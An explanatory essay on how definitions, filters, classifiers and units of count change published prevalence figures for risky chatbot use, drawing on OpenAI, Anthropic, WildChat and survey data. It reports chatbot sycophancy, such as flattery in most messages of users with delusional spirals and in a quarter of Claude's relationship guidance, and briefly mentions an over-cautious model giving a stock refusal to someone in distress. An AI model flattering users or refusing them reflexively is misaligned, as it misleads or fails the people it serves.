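# How definitions and classifiers change the reported share of risky AI use

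## What a prevalence figure for risky AI use is and how it is made

AI companies, academics and survey organisations regularly publish figures for how often people use chatbots in ways that might go badly for them, such as discussing suicide, growing attached to the chatbot or having a delusion confirmed. Each figure is a prevalence, meaning the share of a defined population of messages, conversations or people that has a particular property in a given period. The figures range from hundredths of a percent to most of a population, and much of that spread comes from decisions researchers make before any person or program reads a conversation.

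OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey report for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that 72% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions. These figures could both be right because they measure different things. OpenAI counted messages on one product and looked for signs of a psychiatric emergency. The survey counted people who had at least once talked to software as they might to a friend, and its definition included ChatGPT when teenagers used it that way. A fifteen-year-old who spent one evening role-playing with a character from a TV show belongs in the 72%, but probably never sent a message that belongs in the 0.01%.

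They also concern different kinds of use. Sensitive use touches on matters such as health, distress, sex or intimate relationships, whether or not anything goes wrong. Risky use is use that researchers judge could lead to harm, under a definition they have to state. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. This figure measures sensitive use, and working out how much of that use is risky requires a further judgement. People tend to lose this distinction once a number becomes a headline figure, meaning the single prevalence number that a report leads with and that others repeat.

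### From conversations to a percentage

Suppose a company wants to know how often people turn to its chatbot in distress. Its staff can't read everything. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, notes that users send millions of messages a day, and that reading them would raise privacy problems and expose reviewers to upsetting material. So the company starts with a random sample from a fixed period.

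The next step is filtering, which usually removes business accounts and often automated traffic too. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of usage statistics, covers accounts held by individuals and leaves out enterprise customers and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI notes that the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. Such exclusions matter for a figure about distress because removing work conversations from the total raises the share of personal ones, even if nobody's behavior has changed.

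A second kind of filter, the screening step, uses little compute to decide which conversations go to the main classifier. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, first sets aside messages with no plausible political content and then has two language models label the rest. Screened-out items should stay in the total as non-cases, unlike excluded items, which are removed from it. A true case that is screened out is therefore counted as a non-case.

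The next choice is the unit of count, which can be a message, a conversation, or a user in a given period. OpenAI's 0.01% of messages, for example, corresponds to 0.07% of the people active in a week. Conversations have to be defined before they can be counted, because people leave one chat open for weeks and use it for unrelated topics. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) splits long histories wherever the words in consecutive prompts stop overlapping, which turned over 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people into about 395,000 conversations. A different splitting rule would have given a different total, and so a different percentage for anything counted in conversations.

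The next step is to write a definition of "in distress," which needs a category boundary and a severity threshold. The category boundary is the rule for what kind of content or purpose belongs. It determines whether to count a novelist who wants help describing a depressed character, a student writing an essay on suicide rates, or a man worried about his sister. The severity threshold is the level on a graded scale at which a case starts to count. A definition needs this threshold because a bad week at work and a plan to die are both distress. A study can be strict on one and loose on the other. OpenAI calls its written definitions taxonomies. Its mental health taxonomy is meant to pick up isolated delusions as well as psychosis and mania, while the 0.01% refers to possible emergencies.

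Once the company has a definition, it passes each item to an LLM classifier, a language model that receives a written question ("is the user in distress about their own life?") and returns a label. Finally, the company divides the number of flagged items by the total number of items to get the apparent prevalence, which is the figure before any correction for the classifier's mistakes.

### What the classifier gets wrong

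The mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 conversations really involve a user in distress, meaning that a careful human reader applying the same definition would say so.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
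- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 931 of 980, or 95%.
- Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 18 of 67, or about 27%.
- Apparent prevalence is 67 of 1,000, or 6.7%, when the truth is 2%.

In this example, a classifier that is right at least nine times out of ten on both groups more than triples the figure. This happens because far more people are not in distress, so wrongly flagging 5% of 980 people adds 49 cases, while correctly flagging 90% of 20 adds only 18. The overstatement grows as the behaviour gets rarer. If one conversation in 10,000 were a true case, the same classifier would wrongly flag about 500 others, and the reported prevalence would be about 5% instead of 0.01%. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases, and says it has to accept some false alarms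 to catch a useful share of real cases. Researchers who know a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true prevalence from the apparent figure, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on how accurately they know both rates.

### Anthropic Insights and WildChat

Much of what outsiders know about chatbot use comes through one company tool and one public collection of conversations.

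The tool is Anthropic Insights, which Anthropic called Clio until August 2026. It is designed to produce statistics about private conversations without staff reading them. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, called "facets", and Claude (Anthropic's own model) answers all of them for each conversation in a sample. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives as examples "what task is the user working on?" and whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. If the answer is multiple-choice or a number, the system tallies it. If the answer is a free sentence, the system converts it into a list of numbers that places similar sentences near one another, groups neighbours into clusters, and has Claude write a title and description for each cluster. It discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a further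 automated check removes any that still contain private details. The researcher receives the descriptions and totals. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

Anthropic advises measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using clusters to get a sense of what is inside those categories. It warns that two runs over the same data produce different clusters, and that each conversation can sit in only one, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial transcripts with known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category. This is good evidence that the system can identify topics, but the 2024 tests didn't cover questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour, which most researchers studying risky use need to ask.

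Since nobody can open the underlying conversations, a badly worded question is also hard to catch. Anthropic had outside researchers try out their questions on WildChat before running them on Claude users' data. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, gathered through a free chat site whose visitors agreed, in return for access, that their conversations could be recorded and released. Anyone can download the text, read the conversations a classifier flagged, and judge whether they agree with it.

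WildChat has limitations, however. It holds nearly 4.7 million conversations, but almost 95% of its users have only one, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which also cautions that people who know they are being recorded may behave differently. Each "user" is a scrambled internet address, so one person on two networks can look like two people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats its user-level results with caution for similar reasons, and excludes data from September 2024 onward because near-identical automated prompts dominate it. WildChat's mix of uses also differs from that of a commercial product. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes WildChat as skewed towards casual and creative use, and reports that some questions that had worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

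### Who publishes the figures, and what they can see

A company can see far more of how its own product is used than outsiders can. It holds all the traffic up to the present and can link messages to accounts, which is how OpenAI can report a share of weekly users. It can't see what the same person does on a competitor's app or what happens after a conversation ends. Outsiders' main complaint is that companies choose what to release. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford doctoral student Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Tamkin and colleagues, writing from inside a company, concede that competition gives providers a reason to withhold usage data even when releasing it would serve the public.

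Academics study conversations in several ways, and the newest is through the company. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use its data to study their own questions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), from a Stanford team, analyses 249,834 conversations that the team never saw. Anthropic agreed not to interfere with the findings, but it redacted or removed clusters covering 4.28% of the conversations, on the ground that they described ways around its safeguards. Those omissions hardly matter for a study of how people work with AI, but they could hide every instance of a behaviour that appears in one message in ten thousand.

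Researchers can study public collections of conversations without relying on the company for data, and anyone can check their work. None of these collections is a random sample of AI use, as *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* stresses. WildChat's users came for free access. LMSYS-Chat comes largely from a site where people compare anonymous models, and Tamkin and colleagues found more conversations there that test what a model can do or will refuse. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from links that users had posted publicly, and presumably few people post the conversations they had when they were most distressed.

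Donated chat histories are closer to ordinary private use. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used European data protection law to request their full ChatGPT records, then donated them. Those in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* belonged to a paid panel. These histories let researchers follow one person for months, but the samples are small, and people who are ashamed of their history can decline to take part. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, pools seven existing datasets of conversations shared with consent, yet contains only 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people.

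Survey researchers don't see conversations, but they can draw a representative sample of a whole population, including non-users, and ask about every product at once. They can also ask about things that no log reliably records. For example, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure how helpful young people found a chatbot's advice and whether they disclosed using it. However, survey results depend on respondents' memory and candour, and on how questions are worded. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that runs a monthly poll on AI use, warns that rewording a question may change how people report what they do. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. This is far below the 72% for teenagers, but the two figures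 differ in both age group and definition, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of either difference. Questionnaires probably can't measure some kinds of risky use at all. For example, a person whose delusion a chatbot has just confirmed is unlikely to report that this happened.

### Who relies on them

The definition matters to regulators and courts as much as the number does. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a research summary for doctors, notes that duties of care and thresholds for safety testing depend on whether an interaction counts as being about mental health. Regulators have to decide that when they write rules, and courts may have to decide it in lawsuits. Campaigners also bring figures to legislators. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) announced both the 72% figure and the organisation's support for a bill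 to ban such products for minors.

Clinicians use prevalence to decide what to ask patients. Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) cites a *JAMA Psychiatry* article for the figure that 22.2% of Americans aged 18 to 21 have sought mental health advice from AI. The article argues that clinicians should ask their patients how they use AI. A rough figure is enough for that purpose, since the advice would be the same at 15%.

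News coverage can lose the definition behind a prevalence figure, because a headline has no room for it. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) described teenagers who "have used" AI companions "at least once" as teenagers who "use AI for companionship". The public radio station NHPR covered the same survey in *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), but 8% of the teenagers surveyed said they used AI companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions.

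Companies also use these figures to evaluate themselves. OpenAI uses its measurements to track its progress from one model to the next, but warns that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools keep changing.

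## Choosing which conversations are counted

Before researchers apply any definition of risky use, they settle which conversations go into the total, and they usually start by taking some out. How far this moves the figure depends on how much they take out and how unusual it is. Write *x* for the share they drop, *D* for the rate of the behaviour among the dropped conversations, and *K* for the rate among the ones they keep. The rate in the full set is *xD* + (1 − *x*)*K*, but the report gives *K*, so the exclusion shifts the figure by

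*x*(*K* − *D*)

Excluding conversations changes the reported rate of a behaviour only if the behaviour is more or less common in them than in the rest. Even a small exclusion can change the rate greatly if it contains most of the cases. Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations, for breaking its usage policies, before the Stanford team behind *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* received its results. If someone used the same data to count a forbidden behaviour that occurred in 0.1% of the kept conversations and 10% of the removed ones, the reported rate would be 0.1%. With 5% removed, the true rate would be about 0.6%, six times as high.

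### The usual exclusions

| What researchers leave out | Likely effect on the reported share of sensitive or risky use |
|---|---|
| Business accounts and API traffic | Raises it, because most of this traffic is work |
| People who opt out of data sharing | Probably lowers it, but outsiders can't check |
| Under-18s | Lowers figures for companionship; unclear for the rest |
| Languages other than English | Unknown |
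| Conversations that aren't about work | Lowers it a lot |
| Refused, explicit or rule-breaking conversations | Lowers it, sometimes to zero |

Other companies' software sends requests to a model through its API. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives separate results for API traffic and for conversations in Anthropic's own apps, which is helpful because the two have little in common. But a consumer figure that leaves out API traffic doesn't cover people who use the same model through another firm's companion app.

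OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use made several of these exclusions. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University, lists business and education accounts, under-18s and people who weren't logged in among those excluded. OpenAI also left out users who had opted out of letting it train on their messages. This probably lowers the reported share of risky use, because someone about to describe an affair or an eating disorder has more reason than most to opt out. But programmers protecting an employer's code also have reason to opt out, and excluding them could have the opposite effect. Nobody outside the company knows how many users of each kind were left out.

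The Common Sense Media survey found that teenagers use AI companions a lot, so excluding minors would lower a count of *people* with a companion habit. But teenagers also send a lot of homework, so excluding them could raise or lower the share of *messages* that are emotional.

Limiting a study to English can remove a large share of conversations. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) reports that English makes up 52% of the largest public WildChat release and 61% of ShareChat. In Google's AI & Economy ATLAS, a study of 15 million interactions with its Gemini products, English is about a third of query volume. The rate of risky use in English conversations might be higher or lower than the rate across all languages, and researchers who drop the other languages before labelling can't find out which.

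The days and hours sampled also affect which conversations are counted. IANS's *93 pc of AI conversations produce tangible outcomes* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's June 2026 data, personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and requests for sleep advice clustered in the small hours. If some behaviour occurred in 2% of personal conversations and nowhere else, it would make up 0.7% of a weekday sample and almost 1% of a weekend sample.

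### The AI Observatory and the work filter

The AI Observatory, which Reuel and Shayne Longpre lead, provides the clearest measurement of one such filter's effect. Its August 2026 release holds 24,521 conversations with 52 models. Guo dates the conversations to between 2023 and 2025. The team applied the filtering method that Anthropic had published for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work, and it removed 48% of the conversations. Scott reports in *half of real chatbot conversations get filtered out of the usage reports* that the removed conversations skewed towards health, relationships and adult topics.

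Two pairs of numbers from this exercise have circulated: 44.2% against 31.2% for health and relationships, and 7.9% against 2.1% for adult or illicit content. People disagree about what they compare. Ready Thoughts' *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026), a personal blog post, presents the higher number in each pair as the Observatory's and the lower as Anthropic's published figure. If that were right, the gap would reflect both differences between the two groups of users and the effect of the filter. On the other reading, which fits Scott's account, both numbers come from the Observatory's data and compare the conversations the filter drops with the ones it keeps.

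The second reading is very probably correct. "Health & Relationships" and "Adult & Illicit Content" are the Observatory's own categories. Anthropic's index sorts conversations by occupational task and has no categories with those names, so it's hard to see where a published Anthropic figure of 31.2% would have come from.

The arithmetic points the same way. If 44.2% is the rate in the dropped 48% and 31.2% the rate in the kept 52%, then the rate across the whole collection is about 37.4%. Suh and Chang applied the same scheme to three public datasets and put health and relationships at 37.3% of WildChat-1M, 35.3% of LMSYS-Chat and 36.1% of ShareGPT, an older collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. On the blog's reading, 44.2% would be the rate for the whole Observatory, well above all three. This isn't conclusive, because Suh and Chang used English conversations only and the Observatory's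 mix is different. (The adult-content pair can't settle it, since the three datasets vary too much on that topic.)

So the filter would lower the health and relationships figure from about 37% to 31%. It would lower adult or illicit content from about 4.9% to 2.1%, a larger relative change that removes more than half of the category before any of it is assessed for risk. Ready Thoughts also gives 27.5% against 5.66% for harassment and hate, and 16.7% against 2.4% for sexual content. Those figures probably have a different denominator, because it would be odd for sexual content to be more common than the whole adult category in the same set of conversations. The formula can't be applied to them until that denominator is known.

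Anthropic has good grounds for its filter, because it served the study's purpose. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first Economic Index paper, matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. A conversation about a breakup has no sensible place in that catalogue. Anthropic also disclosed the step. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's societal impacts team, described taking about a million conversations from one week and keeping only those "actually about work." Academics with no product to protect have filtered conversations in the same way. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) filtered WildChat for "Occupational Relevancy," on the grounds that unrelated chats would make its index less accurate.

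A share from a work index is misleading when quoted as a share of all AI use. A reader who learns that some personal topic is a small part of the Index may conclude that people rarely bring it to a chatbot, when the filter has already removed most of the conversations where it would come up. This matters less for newer editions, since Anthropic was publishing the share of personal use by June 2026.

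The 48% figure is also limited because it describes conversations that researchers had collected for other purposes, and Anthropic argues that public datasets skew towards casual use. Based on Anthropic's weekday and weekend figures, a filter that removed all personal use from Claude would probably drop somewhat less than 48% of conversations over a full week. The share also depends on the mix of products. Scott reports that in the Observatory's data, people went to Claude for coding, Gemini for role-play and ChatGPT for homework, so a pool with more Gemini conversations would have lost a different share.

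### What public collections leave in and take out

Public data can be used in place of company figures that leave out personal conversations, but it is also filtered, and some of its filters exclude more than Anthropic's do.

WildChat-4.8M, the largest release, is highly repetitive. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* discarded everything from September 2024 onward because of automated prompts. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cleaned the whole dataset. Removing duplicates, conversations that also appeared in the earlier WildChat-1M, and non-English conversations left 1,016,665. A filter for repeated seven-word phrases then cut that to 247,830. Suh and Chang used a similar filter, which looked for seven-word phrases that occurred more than 100 times in a dataset's opening prompts. Their cleaning removed 87% of the English conversations in WildChat-4.8M,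 including the overlap with the older release, but only 5% of those in ShareChat.

A lot of WildChat looks like API traffic sent through a chat window. Presumably some visitors realized that a free site with good models could replace a paid API, and used programs to send it the same instructions thousands of times with a different product name or paragraph inserted.

The phrase filter can substantially change the reported rate of rare behaviour. Suppose 1,000 of those 1,016,665 conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and that people typed all of them in their own words. The rate is 0.1% before the filter and 0.4% after it. For a figure about people, the filtered rate is surely closer to the truth, because a script can't be in distress. But the filter can't distinguish a script from many people sending the same text. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards,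 spread by copying, so the filter could remove real people's attempts and lower the reported rate of deliberate misuse.

WildChat's publishers also removed 1.54 million conversations they had labelled toxic, about a third of the full collection, before releasing the public version of WildChat-4.8M, which has 3.2 million. A study of the public version can therefore count only the sexual or abusive conversations that the publishers did not label toxic.

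The original *WildChat* (2024) paper ran two toxicity classifiers over users' messages. Detoxify flagged 8.12% and OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. A rule that drops a message when either classifier flags it would therefore remove about 10.4% of messages, nearly three times as many as a rule that requires both. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found many erotic and explicit prompts in the "non-toxic" part of the data. It also found that explicit prompts made up 43.5% of requests for stories, against 8.5% of WildChat as a whole, so a study that sampled only story requests would report about five times the rate of one that sampled everything.

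These choices can even reverse a ranking of datasets. The *WildChat* paper found more toxicity in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat or ShareGPT. Suh and Chang found adult or illicit content in 4.6% of WildChat-1M, 10.4% of LMSYS-Chat and 1.8% of ShareGPT. The rankings may differ partly because toxicity and adult content are different properties. Another likely reason is that Suh and Chang used a WildChat release of 837,989 conversations, about 200,000 fewer than the original. The missing conversations are apparently those the publishers had labelled toxic.

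ShareGPT's compilers filtered out inappropriate examples. LMSYS-Chat, by contrast, drew visitors who were testing models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that they tended to open with adversarial and explicit prompts. A request for pornography is counted as adult content whether the person wants it or is only checking if the model will write it.

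ShareChat seems to avoid much of this. Yan and colleagues argue that collections like LMSYS-Chat distort behaviour by putting every model behind the same plain interface, whereas people normally use particular products with particular features. ShareChat includes conversations from those products, but only if a user shared them and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, then saved the link. Relying on shared conversations probably leaves out private distress, but it might also favour conversations in which chatbots behave strangely, since people like to pass on bizarre answers. The same collection could therefore understate one kind of risky use and overstate another.

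ShareChat's conversations are also unevenly split among its five chatbots. In the release that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined, 94,086 of 129,584 conversations came from ChatGPT and 911 from Claude, so a rate for all five is mostly a rate for ChatGPT. The same paper cautions that a contrast between ShareChat and WildChat combines differences in how the data were collected, where users live and which model versions they had.

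Reweighting the data so that each topic has the share it has in ordinary use may not correct for all this. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages, with telltale markers such as privacy tags removed. It was right 53% of the time, where chance is 14%. They then tested pairs of datasets, selecting conversations that matched on topic, task, type of follow-up and length. Matching lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, where chance is 50%. The people in these datasets write differently even when they're asking about the same things. Some of these differences may be stylistic and have no bearing on risk, but a researcher who has matched the topics can't assume that the populations match in other ways.

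### Studies that drop the risky conversations first

Some researchers deliberately remove sensitive conversations for reasons that suit their research question. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), which tests how earlier parts of a conversation affect a model's final answer, excludes conversations involving self-harm, explicit sexual content, dangerous wrongdoing and high-stakes medical, legal or financial requests. It does so partly to protect privacy and partly because judging the answers would require specialists. These exclusions and the paper's other eligibility rules reduced one of its two sources from 1,477 conversations to 544. Because the paper excludes self-harm conversations, their near-absence from its sample doesn't show that they are rare in actual use.

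*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 of the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, after removing those where the model refused at once and those that WildChat's metadata marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. This is a reasonable way to study failures in ordinary tasks, but the resulting failure rate applies only to conversations that passed these filters. It would leave out, for example, a conversation where an over-cautious model failed someone in distress by immediately giving a stock refusal.

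Filters can also unintentionally change whose conversations are in a sample. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) studies how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, drawing partly on transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users. The researchers removed very short transcripts and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity, which cut the donated transcripts from 553 to 145. This left 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI, where people do a great deal of role-play. Replika's share of the sample rose from about a tenth to a third, so any average over both apps would shift towards Replika even if no message were relabelled. The filter suits the paper's question, and the paper is careful about the self-selection of donors, but its percentages don't describe companion-app use in general.

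### Rates from samples chosen because something went wrong

Studies that instead select conversations for known or suspected problems report very large percentages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It found sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of honesty, in over 80% of the assistant's messages.

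The 80% figure is useful for understanding how a delusion develops over thousands of messages. But the 19 people are in the study because things went so badly for them, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often chatbots are sycophantic. It also doesn't show that sycophancy *caused* the harm. Testing that would require applying the same labels to the long conversations of people who came out fine. If those conversations were 75% sycophantic, the 80% would reflect the labeling standard more than anything about delusions, whereas if they were 20% sycophantic, the difference would be alarming.

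Test sets are selected samples too. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, began with about 3.2 million WildChat conversations. Keeping only English and removing duplicates left 1,442,077, and a small language model picked out 560,969 of those as plausible casual chat. Increasingly capable models then narrowed these to 1,047 queries likely to provoke one of nine kinds of bad behaviour. If a chatbot misbehaves on half of those queries, that rate applies to hard queries, not to ordinary conversations. Dividing 1,047 by 1.4 million doesn't give the prevalence of such queries either, because the procedure was designed to find clear examples and could discard true cases.

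The 2025 OpenAI post that reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages also gave results on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI chose examples that were likely to draw bad answers, and said that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. An earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and the updated version 92%. It doesn't follow that ChatGPT had been mishandling 73% of users in crisis. OpenAI needs difficult examples because a test that every model passes can't show whether the next model is better.

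The 92% isn't an estimate of everyday performance either, and the improvement may partly reflect how the test cases were chosen. If testers pick cases because an older model failed on them, that model will look worse than it is, and even a replacement that is no better overall will seem like an improvement. How much this affects OpenAI's result depends on which model's failures were used to select the cases.

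A single study can cover several populations, and anyone quoting it can choose among them. In 2026, Anthropic examined how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked it for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 25% of guidance conversations about relationships and 9% of guidance conversations overall. Guidance made up about 6% of all conversations, so conversations with sycophantic guidance made up about 0.5% of the total (9% of 6%).

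So, using the same labels and data, a critic can say that Claude is sycophantic 25% of the time and a defender can say 0.5%. The 25% is the relevant number for someone about to ask Claude whether to leave their husband, while the 0.5% is the share of Claude's total traffic that consists of sycophantic guidance.

The 0.5% is the easiest of the three figures to misquote, because it sounds like the rate of sycophancy in all conversations. It would be that rate only if Claude were never sycophantic in the remaining 94%, where people were asking for other things. If someone shows Claude a weak business plan or a bad first novel and Claude calls it brilliant, that is also sycophancy, but the 0.5% includes the conversation only in its denominator.

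## Choosing the unit: messages, conversations, people or survey answers

Researchers who agree on which conversations to include can still report very different percentages for the same behaviour, because they also have to decide what counts as one case. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, for example, OpenAI estimated both a share of messages and a share of weekly ChatGPT users for each of three kinds of risk.

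| Risk | Weekly users | Messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) | 3 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

To see why the user shares are larger, write *U* for the share of weekly users who send at least one flagged message, *k* for the average number of flagged messages those users send in the week, and *m* for the average number of messages that all users send. The share of messages is then

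*M* = *U* × *k* / *m*

The share of messages flagged is smaller than the share of users flagged whenever flagged users send fewer flagged messages than an average user sends in total. OpenAI's 2025 usage study counted over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 22 a week for each of 800 million weekly users. At that rate, someone flagged for psychosis or mania sent about three flagged messages in the week, and someone flagged for emotional attachment sent about four. These estimates are loose, partly because OpenAI rounds its shares to two decimal places. The 0.01% of messages flagged for psychosis or mania could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so rounding alone could put the figure anywhere between one and a half and five flagged messages per person.

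The suicide ratio is harder to interpret because the definition changes along with the unit. OpenAI counted users only if they showed explicit signs of planning or intent, but its count of messages also included implicit signs and ideation (thinking about suicide without necessarily planning it). Someone who wrote "everyone would be better off without me" could therefore add to the 0.05% of messages without adding to the 0.15% of users.

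If OpenAI had used the broader definition for both, the share of users would almost certainly have been above 0.15%. It would have been 0.25% or 0.35% if the ratio were 5 or 7, as it was for the other two risks. There's no strong reason to expect the same ratio for suicide, but the broader definition could plausibly have doubled the figure that most news reports led with.

### From percentages to headcounts

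ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people. Platformer, a technology newsletter, did the same calculation for psychosis or mania and got 560,000.

Multiplying the share of *messages* by the number of *users* gives a wrong count of people. The news site Decrypt reported "nearly 400,000" users. None of OpenAI's user shares gives that number, but 0.05% of 800 million is 400,000, so Decrypt very probably applied the suicide share for messages to people. A reader could have caught the mistake from the definitions alone. Anyone who shows explicit signs of planning suicide also meets the broader definition that OpenAI used for messages, so the broader group can't be a third of the size of the narrower one. Applying the 0.05% to 2.5 billion daily messages gives about 1.25 million messages a day.

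Adding categories together can also count the same people twice. Platformer's introduction to its article said that "millions" of people each week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each group has 1.2 million people, which makes 2.4 million if nobody belongs to both. But OpenAI notes that some users show more than one type of risk, so the total could be between 1.2 and 2.4 million. It reaches two million only if no more than 400,000 people are in both groups. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* is vaguer, referring to "potentially millions of users' conversations" that indicate emotional reliance. This could mean millions of users or millions of conversations, and OpenAI had reported neither.

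Headcounts can also rise because a product gains users, even if the risk to each user stays the same. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At an unchanged 0.15%, that would be 1.35 million people, or 150,000 more than in October. But the February post gives no new percentages, so outsiders can't tell whether the 0.15% still held.

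OpenAI's later disclosures don't settle this. Its first report on teenagers, published in October 2026, found that fewer than 2% of them used ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. The story doesn't give the period this figure covers, and 2% on a typical day would be far more worrying than 2% over several months.

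OpenAI also disclosed how many referrals it made to the police. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) criticises this count for having no baseline. Even with a baseline, the count would depend on which threats OpenAI noticed and chose to pass on, so it couldn't show how often users plan violence. In *ChatGPT teen safety*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

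### From conversations to people

Researchers often have a rate per conversation and want to know how many people are affected. They can't work this out from the rate alone, because the number of people also depends on how the cases are spread across users.

Take 0.076%, the share of Claude conversations in which Anthropic found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and suppose that everyone has ten conversations a week. If every conversation carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance that a person has at least one bad conversation in *n* is

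1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *n* = 10, this gives 0.76% of users in a week. Over a year, *n* is 520, so a risk of less than one in a thousand per conversation would affect about 33% of users.

But independence is a strong assumption. Someone who is becoming delusional will probably return to the same subject the next day, while someone who uses Claude to fix spreadsheets may never have such a conversation. Suppose instead that only 1% of users are vulnerable, and that each of their conversations carries a 7.6% risk. The overall rate per conversation is still 0.076%, but the share of users affected in a year can't exceed 1%. In a more extreme case, a few users each have 50 conversations a week, all of them bad.

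| Who has the bad conversations | Users affected in a week | Users affected in a year | Chance that a user affected one week is affected the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with equal risk | 0.76% | 33% | 0.76% |
| A vulnerable 1% of users | 0.55% | 1% | 55% |
| A few heavy users | 0.015% | 0.015% | 100% |

A weekly figure would barely distinguish the first two rows, but they differ by a factor of 33 over a year. The problems they describe also differ, since a company could concentrate its help on a vulnerable 1% but would have to change the product for everyone if all users faced equal risk.

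The last column of the table suggests that the most useful figure a company could publish is how many of the users flagged in one week were flagged again in the next. Outsiders could then tell whether the cases were concentrated among a few users. The number of cases per user, or the share of users flagged at least once over a week, a month and a year, would also help. A company that links conversations to accounts could calculate and publish all of these figures without releasing anyone's messages.

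The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's 0.15%, or 1.2 million people a week. The yearly figure would still be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but about 60 million, or 7.5% of users, if each week's cases were independent of the last. Suicidal periods can last for weeks and come back, so the true number is presumably well below 60 million, but OpenAI's post doesn't narrow it further.

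There is good evidence that chatbot use itself is very uneven. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, analysed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into chatbot apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records keystrokes. The median user appeared in the data on 4 days, the mean was 12.6 days, and one person appeared on 247 of the 273 days.

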